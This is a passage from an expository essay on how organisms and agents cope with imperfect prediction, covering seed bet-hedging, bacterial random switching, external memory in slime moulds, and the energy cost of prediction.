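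Limited memory could be such an obstacle. Suppose an animal can store only "snake" or "no snake" for each bush, and later uses that record to decide whether to keep away. If meeting a snake is 100 times as bad as avoiding a bush, the animal should store "snake" whenever the chance of one is above 1%, so most of its records of snakes may be false. An animal that could store the probability itself could record "2%" and still keep away. A false record does harm if the animal uses it for another decision. A person who wrongly believes there is a snake nearby loses little by avoiding a path, but a lot by moving a whole camp.

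The theory is also hard to test, because one can explain almost any bias afterwards by assuming that one kind of error did more harm than another. For example, one can explain timidity by assuming that missed dangers did more harm than missed opportunities, and overconfidence by assuming the reverse. A convincing test would first measure the harm from each kind of error and then predict the direction of the bias.

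### Seeds that wait

The rule for the gazelle minimises the average harm from its errors. Averages can be misleading if a single bad year can wipe out a whole lineage. Dan Cohen studied this problem in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), using a model of an annual plant. Each seed in the soil either germinates, producing new seeds if conditions are good, or stays dormant until a later year.

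Suppose good and bad years are equally likely and nothing reveals in advance which is coming. A seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed always survives. If a fraction *g* of the seeds germinates, a good year multiplies the number of seeds by 1 − *g* + 4*g*, or 1 + 3*g*, and a bad year multiplies it by 1 − *g*. In the long run half the years are good, so the typical yearly growth factor is

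$$\sqrt{(1+3g)(1-g)}=\sqrt{1+2g-3g^2}$$

This is highest when 2 − 6*g* = 0, or *g* = 1/3. A good year then doubles the number of seeds and a bad year reduces it by a third:

| Share of seeds that germinates | Average yearly factor | Long-run yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One third | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| Half | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Two thirds | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| All | 2.00 | 0 |

A lineage in which a third of the seeds germinates grows by about 15% a year. If all the seeds germinate, the average yield is the highest possible, but the first bad year kills the whole lineage. After ten years, this second lineage has an average of 1,024 seeds for each original seed, because it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having about a million per original seed and otherwise has none. Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed more generally in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* that a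 population's expected size can grow without limit while its extinction becomes almost certain.

Biologists call Cohen's strategy bet-hedging. It works without a forecast, but it doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. Two thirds of the seeds stay dormant in each good year, and a third germinate and die in each bad one. If the seeds could predict the coming year, they would all germinate in good years and all stay dormant in bad ones, and the lineage would double every year on average instead of growing by 15%.

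The best fraction of seeds to germinate depends on the yield in good years. With a hundredfold yield, it is 49%. Rees (1994) cites Cohen's result that when yields are large, the best fraction roughly equals the chance of a good year. He also notes that real seeds die in the soil, so a plant whose seeds never germinated would go extinct too.

A seed's own age may also provide some information about the coming year, without the seed sensing anything outside itself. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* extends Cohen's model to a world in which disasters strike at random but last for a typical number of years. During a disaster, most seeds in the soil come from the last good year, so a seed's age roughly shows how long the disaster has lasted. If disasters usually last three years, germinating is safer for a three-year-old seed than for a one-year-old seed.

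In 2014, Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable tested the theory on 12 species of annual plants in the Sonoran Desert, using long-term records of how many seeds germinated, survived and reproduced. They found that delayed germination met the criteria for bet-hedging in every species. Their predictions closely matched the plants' actual germination, but only when the model included competition among seedlings. Crowding reduces the benefit of germinating in good years, when many other seeds sprout too.

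Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2022), in *Bet hedging is not sufficient to explain intraspecific variation in germination patterns*, found much weaker support for bet hedging in 20 populations of a Californian wildflower. Using 15 years of monitoring, they concluded that dormancy improved long-term growth in only seven populations. Their model predicted two to five times as much germination as they observed. It left out competition, as did the version that failed for the desert plants, and this omission may explain part of the gap. But if the plants were hedging, we would expect populations that faced greater risks to keep more of their seeds dormant, and they didn't.

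Plants can also combine hedging with prediction. In *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (2016), Gremer, Kimball and Venable found that the desert species gained from adjusting their germination to conditions, but that their predictions were too unreliable to replace hedging.

### Bacteria that switch at random

Some bacteria hedge similarly. In a colony of genetically identical *E. coli*, a few cells at any time grow very slowly, and these often survive antibiotics that kill the others. *Integrative biology of persister cell formation* describes a simple model in which the best share of such cells equals the chance of a disaster. This matches Cohen's result for large yields, in which half the seeds stay dormant if half the years are bad.

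A cell could instead sense a change and respond to it, but the machinery for sensing uses resources. In 2005, Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler worked out when sensing is worth those resources. In their model, each environment favours a different type of cell. Some organisms sense the environment and switch to the right type, while others switch at random. For random switching, the best rate of change from one type to another is the probability that the environment favouring the first type is followed by the one favouring the second, divided by the average duration of the first environment.

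For example, suppose there are two environments that each last 100 hours on average. Well-suited cells grow at a rate of 1 per hour, and the others don't grow at all. Each cell should then switch type with a chance of about 1% per hour. At any time, about 1% of the cells are of the wrong type, and when the environment changes, the descendants of those cells take over within a few hours. If cells with a sensor switch to the right type at a rate of 1 per hour, the sensor is worthwhile only if it slows growth by less than 4.2%, according to Kussell and Leibler's formula. If each environment lasts 1,000 hours, the limit falls to 0.65%, because the sensor slows the cells down all the time but they rarely need it.

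The cells don't need to measure how often the environment changes, because natural selection favours lineages with suitable switching rates. A lineage with the wrong rates grows more slowly, and part of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of changes that occur and the distribution for which its rates would be best. This divergence also measures the excess error of a forecast, so a lineage's switching rates can be treated as an implicit forecast whose error slows its growth.

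*The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* recommends random switching for a different situation, where the surroundings give no useful information or change before a cell can process that information. This is compatible with Kussell and Leibler's result, since a sensor can fail to be worth maintaining either because the cell rarely needs it or because the sensor reacts too late.

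Kussell and Leibler checked their theory by simulation. In 2009, Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues reported laboratory evidence that random switching can evolve. They kept 12 populations of bacteria in conditions that repeatedly favoured new types of cell, and in two of the populations, bacteria evolved to switch rapidly between types at random.

Hedging requires something an agent can divide, such as many offspring. A gambler can divide his money, and in 1956 John Kelly derived the rule for how much to bet. With a 50% chance of winning three times the stake, the rule is to bet a third of his money, the same fraction as with the seeds. An animal that has to either flee or stay can't do part of each. Hedging also fails if no option survives the disaster, as when a bulldozer removes the soil along with dormant seeds that would have survived a drought.

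### Changing the task

An agent can try to reduce how much it has to predict, instead of hedging against what it can't. The simplest way is to ignore differences that don't affect what it should do, as in Savage's small worlds. *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist* (1967) extends Cohen's seed model by adding a signal that gives the seeds some information about the coming year. It shows that a plant loses no growth if it doesn't distinguish between signals that call for the same response.

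Suppose the plant could distinguish eight equally likely levels of autumn rain, which would take three bits. If one response is best for the four driest levels and another is best for the four wettest, one bit is enough. The two-state machine for predicting 0, 0, 1 couldn't save memory this way, because it had to use its current state to find the next one. A plant doesn't have this problem because it receives a new signal every year. But the grouping may become harmful if the world changes, as the mayflies' world did when people built roads.

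An agent can also store information outside its body. A waiter with a notepad can take twelve orders without forgetting any. External memory doesn't require a brain. In 2012, Chris Reid and colleagues placed slime moulds, which are single giant cells, in a U-shaped trap in front of some sugar. A slime mould leaves a trail of slime and tends to avoid places that already have slime, so the trail records where it has been. Almost all the slime moulds found their way around the trap. When the researchers covered the surface with slime beforehand, which made the trail useless, only about a third did.

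External memory can remove errors that no machine with finitely many states can avoid by itself. For example, such a machine will keep missing 1s in the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, ..., where each run of 0s is one longer than the last. It can predict them if it has a pencil and an endless strip of paper with one stroke for each 0 in the previous run. The machine moves along one stroke for each new 0, and when it reaches the end, it adds a stroke for the extra 0. It then predicts a 1, turns round and repeats the process in the other direction. It needs only a few internal states and never makes another mistake.

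The theorems about memory still hold, because notes on paper are extra memory, like the clock that counts coin tosses. Real notes take time to write and read, and they can get lost. They are also part of the world the agent must cope with, so other agents can change them. A walker who marks her route with piles of stones will go wrong if someone moves them.

An agent can change its surroundings so that a small memory is enough to predict them. A machine with two states can't predict the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, but if it could remove one 0 from each repetition, the sequence would alternate between 0 and 1, and two states would be enough. Animals simplify their surroundings in this sense when they build shelters. Honeybees keep the part of the hive that holds their young at about 35 °C, so the larvae don't need to respond to the weather. The adults fan when it is hot and produce heat with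 their flight muscles when it is cold, both of which use up honey.

The errors that remain in a simplified world tend to be rare but serious. A levee keeps ordinary floods out of a town, but geographers have long warned that it also encourages people to build on low ground. A flood that does come over the top then destroys more than it would have without the levee.

### When better prediction costs energy

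Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory* that an agent whose goal is to gain energy should not always predict as well as it can, even if it has memory to spare.

Their agent alternates between taking an action and receiving an observation, and it stores both physically. An ordered memory can serve as fuel. If a row of bits contains only 0s, a machine can let heat randomise them and turn the heat into useful work, up to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. The agent therefore gains most if it can predict its observations, which makes them ordered from its point of view, and if its actions are random. With *A* for the action, *S* for the observation that follows and *M* for the agent's memory just before that observation, the most it can gain per round, in units of this energy, is the long-run average of

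$$\mathbb{H}(A\mid M)-\mathbb{H}(S\mid M)$$

An agent whose actions don't affect what it observes does best to predict as well as possible, act at random and forget what it did. If its actions do affect its observations, predicting well conflicts with forgetting, because the agent may need to remember an action to predict an observation. A remembered action is no longer random from the agent's point of view, so it provides no energy.

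Fiderer and colleagues give an example with two actions. After action 0 the agent always observes a 0, and after action 1 it observes a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The formula gives these results:

| How often the agent takes action 0 | Does it remember the action? | Energy gained per round (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | no | 0.27 |
| 50% | no | 0.19 |
| 71% | yes | −0.29 |
| 100% | makes no difference | 0 |

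The best agent takes action 0 about 71% of the time and forgets each action before the observation arrives. Its forecasts have an excess error of 0.31 bits per round. One bit of memory would eliminate this error, but remembering would turn the agent's energy gain into a loss. The agent therefore mispredicts because of its goal, and would still do so with more capacity.

At room temperature, the best agent gains only about a hundredth of the energy a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its main energy carrier, and the formula assumes machinery that wastes no energy. No experiment has yet shown an organism giving up accuracy for this reason. Cells spend far more energy on building and running their sensors, as in the calculations for *E. coli*, so this energy use is much more likely to limit how well they predict.
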